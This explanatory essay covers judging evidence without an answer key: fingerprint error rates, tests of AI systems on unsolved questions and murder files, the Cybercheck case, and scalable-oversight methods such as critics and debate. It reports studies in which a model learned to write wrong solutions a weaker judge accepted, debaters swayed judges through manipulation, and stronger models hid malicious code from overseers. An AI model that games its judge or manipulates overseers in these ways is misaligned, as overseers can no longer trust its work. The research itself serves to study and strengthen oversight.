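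This affects the Hale case, because the team dropped Peter Lorne after an examiner excluded his fingerprint. In the study, examiners excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger and, on average, about 88% of the pairs from different people. An exclusion therefore lowers the odds that the print is Lorne's by a factor of about 12, but the print could still be his. The job book is separate evidence in his favour. The team could also ask a second examiner. Ulery and colleagues estimated that one examiner would wrongly exclude 5.3% of all the same-finger pairs in the test, including those with unusable prints, but that two examiners working separately would both exclude only 0.85%. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 0.3%. It is higher because different examiners tend to make the same mistake on distorted prints.

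The examiners knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful than usual. The pairs were also harder than average, and nobody checked the examiners' work, though a laboratory normally would. Error rates in casework could therefore be higher or lower.

### The dispute over "inconclusive"

A newer study by Hicklin and colleagues, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), tested 156 examiners on prints from the FBI's larger current database. Each examiner received 80 pairs from different people and 20 from the same finger. The examiners did not know these proportions, so they could not adjust their answers to fit them (To and Cuellar, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026). Each likelihood ratio in the last column is the first percentage divided by the second.

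| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% | About 300 |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% | About 1/17 |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% | About 1.4 |
| Print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% | About 0.9 |

In these results, the error rate for pairs from different people depends on how the answers are counted. False identifications are 0.2% of all answers, and about 0.3% if only identifications and exclusions are counted. If an inconclusive answer counts as an error, because the examiner failed to exclude another person's print, the rate is about 16% of the comparisons carried out.

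Forensic scientists have argued for years about which rate to report. PCAST suggested leaving inconclusive answers out. Others have proposed counting them as errors when the print contained enough detail for a decision, since examiners could otherwise avoid mistakes by calling hard cases inconclusive. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) compare eight positions in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. They point out that a method which always answers "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero but is useless. They argue that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, and that researchers should publish the whole table instead of one or two rates from it.

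Their solution is convincing, because anyone with the whole table can work out how much weight to give each answer. It also suits AI systems, because a company could otherwise advertise that its system was right in 95% of the cases it answered without mentioning that it had declined to answer nine out of ten cases.

An average can also hide large differences between examiners. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study, so a likelihood ratio of 300 is too low for most of the others and much too high for that person. Swofford and colleagues add that an error rate applies only to the method that researchers tested. If a police force changes the model behind an AI system, rewrites the prompt or turns on web search, it can't assume the old error rate still holds.

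### Five hundred questions without answers

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to test AI models on questions that nobody had answered. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. AI models then removed questions that were vague, easy or impossible to settle objectively, which left 7,685, and people chose the final 500 from these. Most are about mathematics and science, but some are about history or ask readers to identify a half-remembered science fiction book.

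The researchers had no answer key, so they built "validators", AI checkers designed mainly to reject wrong answers. The standard validator has three stages. A model first infers the question from the proposed answer and compares it with the real question. It then looks for factual, arithmetical and logical mistakes. Finally, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage produces three judgements, and the validator rejects the answer if any of them is unfavourable.

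The validators also needed testing, which required questions with known answers. Nie and colleagues used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. This was their surrogate test set, meaning problems with known answers that stand in for problems without them. Five AI models answered 100 questions each, and the validators judged the answers without seeing the key. The published percentages imply that only about 65 of the 500 answers were right. They also give the approximate counts in this table:

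| Validator | Answers passed | Correct answers among them | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked whether the answer is correct | 445 | 59 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's o3, using the three stages | 71 | 22 | 3.0 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both using the three stages and both approving | 40 | 16 | 4.5 |

The simple validator approved nearly everything, so its approval was useless. The strictest one was much better, but 60% of the answers it passed were wrong, and it rejected three-quarters of all the correct answers. Its accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% a validator would have scored by rejecting all 500 answers.

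The researchers also found that as models become more capable, they improve faster at judging answers than at producing them. For example, o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but was right about 65% of the time when judging other models' answers. This is encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests that a model could check work it could not have done. But accuracy exaggerates the validators' ability when most of the answers are wrong. Likelihood ratios are a better measure, and they also improved. With the simple prompt, o3's was about 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the weaker Claude model.

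OpenAI's o3-pro was the most successful model on the 500 unsolved questions. The validator passed its answers to 75 of them, or 15%. People checked 46 of these answers and found four correct. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. People checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator had not detected.

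About 11% of the checked questions therefore had a correct answer, whereas on the surrogate set, 31% to 40% of the answers that passed the better validators were correct. Part of the gap may come from the choice of answers to check, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. But a drop was likely anyway, because unsolved questions are harder. On the surrogate set, about one answer in eight was right before any validation. If only one in 50 was right on the unsolved questions, passing a validator with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 2% to about 6%. So even if a validator works equally well on both sets, a much larger share of the answers it passes can be wrong on the harder one.

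By June 2026 the project's website had added two models, but the number of solved questions was still ten. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 17.6% (88 questions), but no confirmed solutions. Its answers may be wrong, or people may not have checked them. None of the nine models listed came out in 2026, so the count is weak evidence about current systems.

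### Building a test from solved murders

A police force that wants to test an AI system on murder cases needs files whose answers the system can't already know. The best source is probably the force's own archive of solved cases that attracted little publicity. For each case, the testers choose a date before detectives began to suspect the culprit, remove everything written after that date from the file, and give the answer to somebody who will not run the system.

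Testers can also use cases that were solved after the model's training ended. These are harder to find, and the training data may include a newspaper article that named the culprit years before the arrest. Invented cases avoid this problem, and their writers know the answer. But because they know it, they tend to include too many clues that point to the culprit, while real files are full of irrelevant facts.

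The test should include some files from which the testers have removed every trace of the culprit. The right answer for these is "cannot be determined", and naming anyone is a false accusation. These files serve the same purpose as prints from different people in the fingerprint studies.

Suppose the Hale team tests its system on 100 solved murders, each in two versions, with these invented results:

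| | Names the culprit | Names someone else | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit in the file | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Culprit removed | Impossible | 40 | 60 |

A team that had tested only the complete files would have concluded that the system is right 80% of the time when it gives a name (60 out of 75). But nobody knows whether an unsolved file contains the killer's name. If half of such files do, the same system, behaving the same way, would be right about 52% of the time when it gives a name. If only one in five does, the figure falls to about 26%.

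The testers should also try a crude method on the same files, such as naming the suspect who appears on the most pages. Detectives write more about someone as they begin to suspect them, even if they have not yet said so. If the crude method does as well as the AI system, the system may only be picking up the detectives' suspicions.

### How many cases are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If a system's true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in n cases is

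(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually look for the highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time. For 300 cases:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A system with no errors in 300 cases could therefore still be wrong about once in a hundred. Dividing three by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately. A perfect score in 30 cases is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 3,000 cases to bring the limit down to 0.1%. The same reasoning applies when there are some errors, so the six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, roughly twice the observed rate.

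The calculation requires separate cases. Running a system thirty times on each of ten murder cases gives 300 answers, but they count as only ten cases because the system may make the same mistake every time it reads a given file.

When several systems are tested, the one with the best score may have been lucky. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score in 300 cases. If a police force tests twenty such systems, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. The force should test the winner again on new files before believing its score.

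### Why a good score can mislead

Leakage is the most obvious danger, because the model may have learned the verdict in training or could find it with a web search. Testers can check for this by giving the model only the victim's name and the date, and dropping the case if the model names the culprit. They can also change the names and places in the file, although this won't disguise a very unusual crime. Bellingcat took a similar precaution when it used unpublished photographs to test geolocation. The files have to stay secret afterwards, because a later model could learn the answers from a published test.

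Even without leakage, the test cases may be easier than the unsolved ones, as with analysts' forecasts. Solved murders are more likely to have reliable witnesses, a suspect who knew the victim, or a culprit who confessed.

Old murders that police eventually solved with DNA are probably the closest substitute for unsolved ones, because detectives had failed for decades to solve them from the files and the answer came from a laboratory. They still differ from the Hale case, since solving them required DNA that was left at the scene and preserved. Testers should report results separately for each kind of file, so that users can look up the results for files most like their own.

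### Checking an AI system against itself

Inconsistent answers to related questions can reveal some of an AI's mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked AI systems questions whose answers, taken together, had to obey a simple rule. A strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge refused bail to a defendant, then granted it after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

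The Hale team can ask its system, in separate runs, how likely it is that each suspect acted alone. Suppose the answers are 60% for the neighbour, 45% for the former shop assistant and 20% for a burglar. At most one of these claims can be true, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 125%, so at least one is too high.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures such contradictions by how much money a gambler could make from them. If the system traded on its own probabilities, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the neighbour did it, 45 cents for one on the assistant and 20 cents for one on the burglar. A gambler who sold it all three would collect $1.25, pay out at most a dollar, and make at least 25 cents whoever the killer was. The researchers found that forecasting systems with fewer contradictions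 tended to have better Brier scores once the events were decided.

Other checks suit a murder file. The team can put the pages in a different order or change the suspects' names, neither of which should affect the answer. It can ask for the probability that the neighbour was at the shop that evening and the probability that he killed Hale there. The first must be at least as high as the second. It can also add an invented witness who saw him leave with blood on his coat, which should not lower the AI's probability that he is guilty.

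Forensic scientists run similar checks on people. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* measured whether examiners reached the same decision when they saw the same prints again, and whether they agreed with one another. Swofford and colleagues note that laboratories can collect such results from real cases, because the checks don't require knowing the correct answer. But the results can only reveal problems. A system that found the retired detective's memo and wrongly named Lorne in every run would pass all these checks.

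### Cybercheck

Police forces across the United States paid for answers from Cybercheck, an automated system made by the Canadian company Global Intelligence. Nobody outside the company had measured its accuracy. Global Intelligence claims that Cybercheck can work out from public internet data where a person was at a given time, even years earlier. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that, according to the company's founder, Adam Mosher, 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches by late 2022.

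In August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, shot at a family in a car and killed a 20-month-old boy. Detectives suspected Phillip Mendoza, but location data from his phone company and from Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, Cybercheck reported that his "cyber profile", a collection of email addresses and other online identifiers, had connected to two wireless devices near the shooting. It rated the finding 93.13% accurate.

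Mendoza's lawyer noticed that the report was for 20 August, but the shooting had happened on 2 August. A police employee had apparently entered the wrong date. Cybercheck then produced a second report with the right date and the same devices, time of day and 93.13% figure. The company stood by both reports and said it was not uncommon to find the same profile in a place on different dates.

Mendoza might have been there on both days, but the identical details make this hard to believe. The mistyped date was an accidental test of the system on a question with a different expected answer. If Cybercheck gives the same result for the right date and a wrong one, its likelihood ratio is about one. Prosecutors withdrew the report before a hearing on whether it was reliable enough for court. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, but that doesn't show the report was sound.

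Mosher testified in 2022 that in about 2,900 searches, only one person had turned out not to be where Cybercheck said. That would be an error rate of 0.03%, lower than the fingerprint examiners' rate of false identifications. But to count the errors, somebody would have to know where all 2,900 people had been, and detectives usually request such searches because they don't know. According to an NBC News report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, defence lawyers objected to the lack of independent vetting, while Mosher put the accuracy at more than 90%.

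Some customers reported very different results. An email provider told Ohio investigators that an address Cybercheck had linked to a suspect had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives visited a house where Cybercheck had supposedly detected a particular router, but the resident, who had lived there for more than twenty years, had never owned one by that name. An analyst in Mississippi said that Cybercheck's information about a missing child was "completely false". Aurora's police called Cybercheck beneficial in two other cases, though neither had led to an arrest.

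Nobody could find the cause of these mistakes because Cybercheck did not keep the data behind its findings. Mosher said there was too much data to store, and that a skilled investigator would reach the same results from public sources. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, reviewed some reports with his team for Wired. He said that finding out when a device had contacted a wireless network normally requires the device, the network's logs or an intercepted signal, none of which is public.

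The courts did not settle the matter either. In two Ohio murder trials, the defence did not challenge the Cybercheck evidence, and both ended in convictions that an appeals court upheld. Other judges excluded the reports unless the company let the defence see its source code. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that one of these exclusions was a mistake, but its reasons were unrelated to whether the technology works. Only one court, in Texas, began a full hearing on the technology's reliability. The hearing ended halfway through when the prosecutor decided not to use the report, which relied on a wireless printer that could no longer be found. In New York State, police had cited Cybercheck when they arrested a man over a 2003 murder, and *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reported that the evidence might not be usable in court.

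Any of these police forces could have tested Cybercheck cheaply. The force could have requested the past locations of thirty of its own officers, with their consent, on dates when duty records showed where they had been, and attached a false address to half of the requests. At the lowest price Wired found, $309 a case, this would have cost less than $10,000. Thirty cases are too few to prove a system accurate, but a system that was wrong a third of the time would have made about ten mistakes.

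## Using AI systems to check evidence that people cannot follow

Anyone on the Hale team could read the whole case file, but some collections of evidence are far too long for that. In another invented example, a dictatorship's secret police had an informer, code-named Heron, in a group of dissidents during the 1980s. Their archive holds 100,000 documents about the group. An AI system reads them all and concludes that Heron was Tomas Reiner, who printed the group's leaflets. A historian who spent two minutes on each document would need about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, and would have forgotten most of the early documents by the end.

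The historians who run the archive can still check the answer if AI systems do most of the reading and people settle only small questions. There are several ways to arrange this, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### Splitting the argument and auditing it

The Hale team split one sentence by hand into four parts. For the Heron archive, an AI system keeps splitting the argument until a person can check each part by reading one or two documents. "Heron was Reiner" becomes "Heron reported on 40 meetings", "Reiner attended all 40" and "no other member attended more than 31". The claim about Reiner's attendance splits into 40 smaller ones, each supported by a document such as a surveillance log of who entered a certain flat on 3 March 1984. Suppose the whole argument splits into 20,000 small claims.

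The historians draw 300 of these claims at random and check them against the documents. They draw the sample only after the AI system has submitted its argument, so that nobody can prepare the chosen claims with special care. At ten minutes each, the checks take 50 hours. If all 300 claims are true, the share of false claims is probably below 1%, by the rule for perfect scores on small tests. The whole argument could still contain nearly 200 false claims.

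Whether 200 false claims matter depends on the structure of the argument. If a few of the attendance claims are wrong, Reiner may still have been at far more of the meetings than anyone else. But if the case depends on one receipt with his signature, a random sample of 300 claims has only a 1.5% chance of including the one about that receipt. The historians should check every claim that could overturn the conclusion if it alone were false, and use random samples for the rest.

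They also have to check whether the larger claims follow from the smaller ones. Reiner's perfect attendance means little if the police had a microphone in the flat and credited what it picked up to Heron.

Checking a sample of the AI system's claims covers only the evidence it cited. To find evidence it ignored, the historians draw documents at random from the archive and check whether each fits the answer. If 2,000 of the 100,000 documents conflict with the answer, a sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one of them, but if only 20 do, the chance of including one is about 6%.

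### A critic that looks for errors

A critic model is an AI system that searches an argument for mistakes. It can find a rare mistake that a random sample would probably miss. It receives the archive and the argument about Reiner, and returns a list of objections with document numbers. One objection might be that the log for 3 March is about a different flat, or that Reiner was in hospital during one of the meetings. A historian then reads only the documents cited in the objections.

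*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier research in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code written by AI models. The critics sometimes invented flaws too. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

In their own experiments, a strong model answered programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also judged each answer after reading only the first model's defence of it. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judge approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

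In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to rely on a critic can test for both conditions first. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a critic may cost much less to run than a long debate without losing much of the benefit.

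The historians can also estimate how many errors a critic misses. They change 100 true claims in the argument to false ones without telling the critic. If it finds 80 of these planted errors and 40 real ones, there are probably about 50 real errors in total, so it missed about ten. The estimate is too low if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones.

Training a critic to win can make it less honest, but it can also help a weaker judge stay reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. They then added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and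 the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic.

In preliminary trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe long texts. A 150-word limit solved this but kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. The historians could set a similar limit and require a document number for every objection.

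### Debate before a judge

In a debate, each AI system defends an answer and attacks the other's. For the Heron archive, it could work like this:

1. One AI system argues that Heron was Reiner, and an equally capable one argues that Heron was Ilse Korda, the group's treasurer.
2. Each presents its best evidence and quotes the documents.
3. Each attacks the weakest claim in the other's case, and the other defends it with a more specific claim.
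4. They continue until they disagree about something a person can check, such as whether the date on a surveillance log is 3 March or 8 March.
5. A historian reads the log and decides who is right about it.

The historian reads very little, but each system has searched all 100,000 documents for the ones most damaging to its opponent.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped lying would be a losing strategy, because an honest opponent needs to expose only one false part of a liar's story. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two AI debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

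In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate.

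In later experiments, debate helped less when the judge could also read the text, so part of its value seems to come from the debaters finding the right passage. That would be useful in an archive that no judge can read, provided the archive contains the right passage.

Real disputes are also harder because judges already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two AI debaters argued opposite sides and answered the judge's questions. In another 448, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right about half the time.

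Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with one adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most worrying, in the 140 sessions where the judge was right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judges were still right at the end. A historian who reads only the AI system's case for Reiner is in the same position as those judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for people. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about little-known technical subjects, and about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser did not help. There were only two possible answers, so 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. Combining people's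 votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised group accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The same researchers had mixed results with AI judges. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman's group had found more encouraging results, with AI judges instructed to imitate particular kinds of people being right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The historians would have to test their own AI judge before letting it replace a person.

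### When the wrong side argues better

A debate helps only if the judge responds to the evidence more than to the way the debaters present it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers made 64 manipulated versions in which one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or early framing to influence the judge. Then 369 people each judged one debate, either a manipulated version or one of four originals.

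The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14. It worked for both sides, so it sometimes helped to convict an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used it. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary manipulation would probably have less effect. But training a system to win debates would select for effective manipulations in much the same way.

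Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is harder to interpret because there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed. The two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

People who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better judges anyway, but the historians could easily ask every judge which documents they based their verdict on.

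AI systems are already better than experts at changing people's minds in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, discuss British political issues with members of the public. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. AI replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

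These were conversations with a single persuader about political opinions. In a debate, an equally persuasive system argues the other side, which should cancel much of the advantage. The result for shorter, slower replies also supports limiting how much the debaters may write.

A large gap in ability between the debaters and the judge remains a problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated language models on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. The models played four games in which a weaker overseer tries to catch or resist a stronger opponent. The results for debate were encouraging, because the debaters' general ability hardly affected how often they fooled the judge, while more capable judges did better.

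The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points with help from models of intermediate strength. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and 10.0% for finding malicious code that the stronger model had hidden in a program. These estimates come from curves fitted to simple games, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern that success usually falls as the gap widens.

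*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the related objection that a debate can become too long or too subtle for its judge to follow. It proposes a procedure based on mediation, in which the AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement. This would give the judge less work, but it can't expose a mistake that both systems make.

### Solving the case again with a different model

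The historians can give a different model the raw archive, but not the first system's answer, argument or notes, and ask it to identify Heron. If the second model also names Reiner, the value of the agreement depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three checkers each decide whether Heron was Reiner, and each is wrong 10% of the time. All three will be wrong in one case in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if their errors coincide completely.

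| How the errors occur | All three wrong | All three right | Odds that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 729 to 1 |
| Half from a shared cause | About 1 in 20 | 81% | About 16 to 1 |
| All from a shared cause | 1 in 10 | 90% | 9 to 1 |

In the middle row, something in the evidence misleads all three checkers in 5% of cases. In the other cases they err independently, and each checker's overall error rate is 10%. Even this partial overlap removes nearly all the benefit of having three checkers. In the last row, the second and third checkers add nothing to the first.

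To measure how far real models share their mistakes, researchers have to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results coincide on 82%. A simple measure of similarity is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Independent models would score 0.

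*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The study applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as the remaining mistakes become too hard for people to find unaided.

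The same researchers found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from another company's more accurate model. A critic or debate judge that resembles the system it is checking might be too lenient in the same way.

Models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another. Both rates are at least roughly double what chance would produce. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on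 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it.

Different AI models usually share more mistakes than different people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Models also share mistakes on obscure subjects. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them.

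Running one model many times doesn't solve this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions into two parts. One part varied randomly from run to run, so averaging many runs would remove it. The other part was each model's average error on a question. These average errors were strongly correlated across models, and averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

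Mixing models may still help. Carro and colleagues asked panels of seven AI judges to discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges changed their answer 16.5% of the time if their assigned belief was correct, but only 8.6% of the time if it was false. In panels of different models, they changed their answer 11.1% of the time if the belief was correct and 27.8% if it was false, so discussion did more to correct mistakes than to spread them.

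The historians can measure the overlap by counting how often both models name the same wrong person in archives where the informer's name is already known. They can also give the models different evidence, for instance the surveillance logs to one and the payment records to the other, so that a misread log cannot mislead both. If the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the historians can start by checking the documents that the two interpret differently. Because models share so many mistakes, a disagreement may be more useful to a checker than an agreement.

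### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate and splitting both require somebody who can point to the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes arguments in which nobody can. In one example, a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't tell which.

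Something similar could happen in the archive. Suppose the AI system attributes 1,000 unsigned notes to Heron and bases its case against Reiner on details in them. The police payroll shows that Heron was paid for only 960 notes, so at least 40 of the attributions must be wrong, but nobody can tell which. If the rules make the opponent pick one note to challenge, it has up to a 96% chance of picking one that Heron did write. It would then lose the debate even though it was right that some of the attributions are wrong.

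In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives probabilities for them without having to find the false part. The estimator can give each of 1,000 notes a 96% chance of being Heron's and give no chance that all of them are. The prover then has to choose a note for which 96% is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to the evidence for that note and continues until it reaches a question that a person can answer. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error. If neither system can identify which notes are false, the prover can't find a large error, and its claim fails.

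Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. However, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ.

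For a chain of 100 claims that must all be true, ρ can be as high as 100, so a 1% doubt about each claim could leave no confidence in the conclusion. The researchers contrast this with the question of whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because many studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed. The case against Reiner is fairly stable if it rests on his attendance at 40 meetings, and very unstable if it rests on a long chain of inferences. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which seems reasonable when the alternative is to accuse someone based on a chain that nobody can check.

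So far this is a mathematical result. The original version had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected in a July 2026 revision. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts it considers at once, so in practice the prover would have to divide 1,000 notes into a few groups, then divide each group again.

### When the archive does not contain the answer

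Most debate experiments use questions that can be answered from the material. Khan's debaters had read the story, and Liu's detective stories contained the clues needed to identify the culprit. In an unsolved case, the deciding fact may be missing. If the secret police shredded Heron's personal file as the dictatorship fell, debaters cannot recover its contents by arguing. The judges of the Rootclaim debate had the same problem, since neither side could supply the early records that investigators had requested from China.

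A debate over whether Heron was Reiner or Korda will produce a winner even if Heron was somebody else. The historians should therefore allow the judge a third verdict, "cannot be determined", and perhaps add a debater who argues for it.

Experiments in which every question has an answer can't reveal this weakness. Researchers could test debate by removing the deciding document from a solved case and counting how often judges still name someone, much as the Hale team tested its system on murder files without the culprit.

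Forgery is worse, because every method can fail for the same reason. Suppose a police officer planted 30 false reports to make the dissidents suspect Reiner and protect the real informer. The claim "Report 4,118 describes a payment to Reiner" is true, so a random audit finds nothing wrong. A critic finds that the 30 reports agree with one another. Both debaters quote them accurately, and a different model that reads the archive from the start also names Reiner. If the officer was careful, having more AI systems read the same text is unlikely to help.

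The historians need evidence that the officer could not have altered. They can ask each of the two debaters which document would most change its case and where a copy might have survived. Both might name the receipts for informers' pay, which the police had to send to the finance ministry. The ministry kept its own archive, so the historians can look for the receipts there.

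## Who declares a case solved, and how to report the result

Suppose the historians find the receipts in the finance ministry's archive, and the ones for Heron carry Tomas Reiner's signature. The historians may now be sure that he was the informer, but a journalist will ask whether anyone has confirmed it. A detective, a jury, a coroner and a journal editor would each mean something different by "confirmed".

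| Who decides | Standard | Who may object | Can the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, by clearing a case | Probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to arrest and charge | Nobody has a formal right to | Yes, the police can reopen the case |
| A criminal court | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant, at trial and on appeal | Appeal courts can quash convictions, but acquittals are usually final |
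| A coroner (in Australia) | More likely than not, with stronger evidence for serious findings | The family and others with a direct interest | Yes, a higher court can set the finding aside |
| A journal | The editor's and reviewers' opinion that the work is sound | Any reader | Yes, by correction or retraction |
| Experts who repeat the work | No fixed standard, but others must get the same result | Anyone | Yes, at any time |
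| A prediction market | The wording of the contract | Traders, usually for a short period | Rarely, once the market has paid out |

### What police mean by "cleared"

American police forces report crimes to the FBI as cleared or not cleared. The FBI's *Offenses Cleared* describes a crime cleared by arrest as "solved for crime reporting purposes". The Kansas City Police Department's *National Incident Based Reporting System* requires that officers have arrested at least one suspect, charged that person, and handed the person over to the courts. Police don't have to wait for a conviction.

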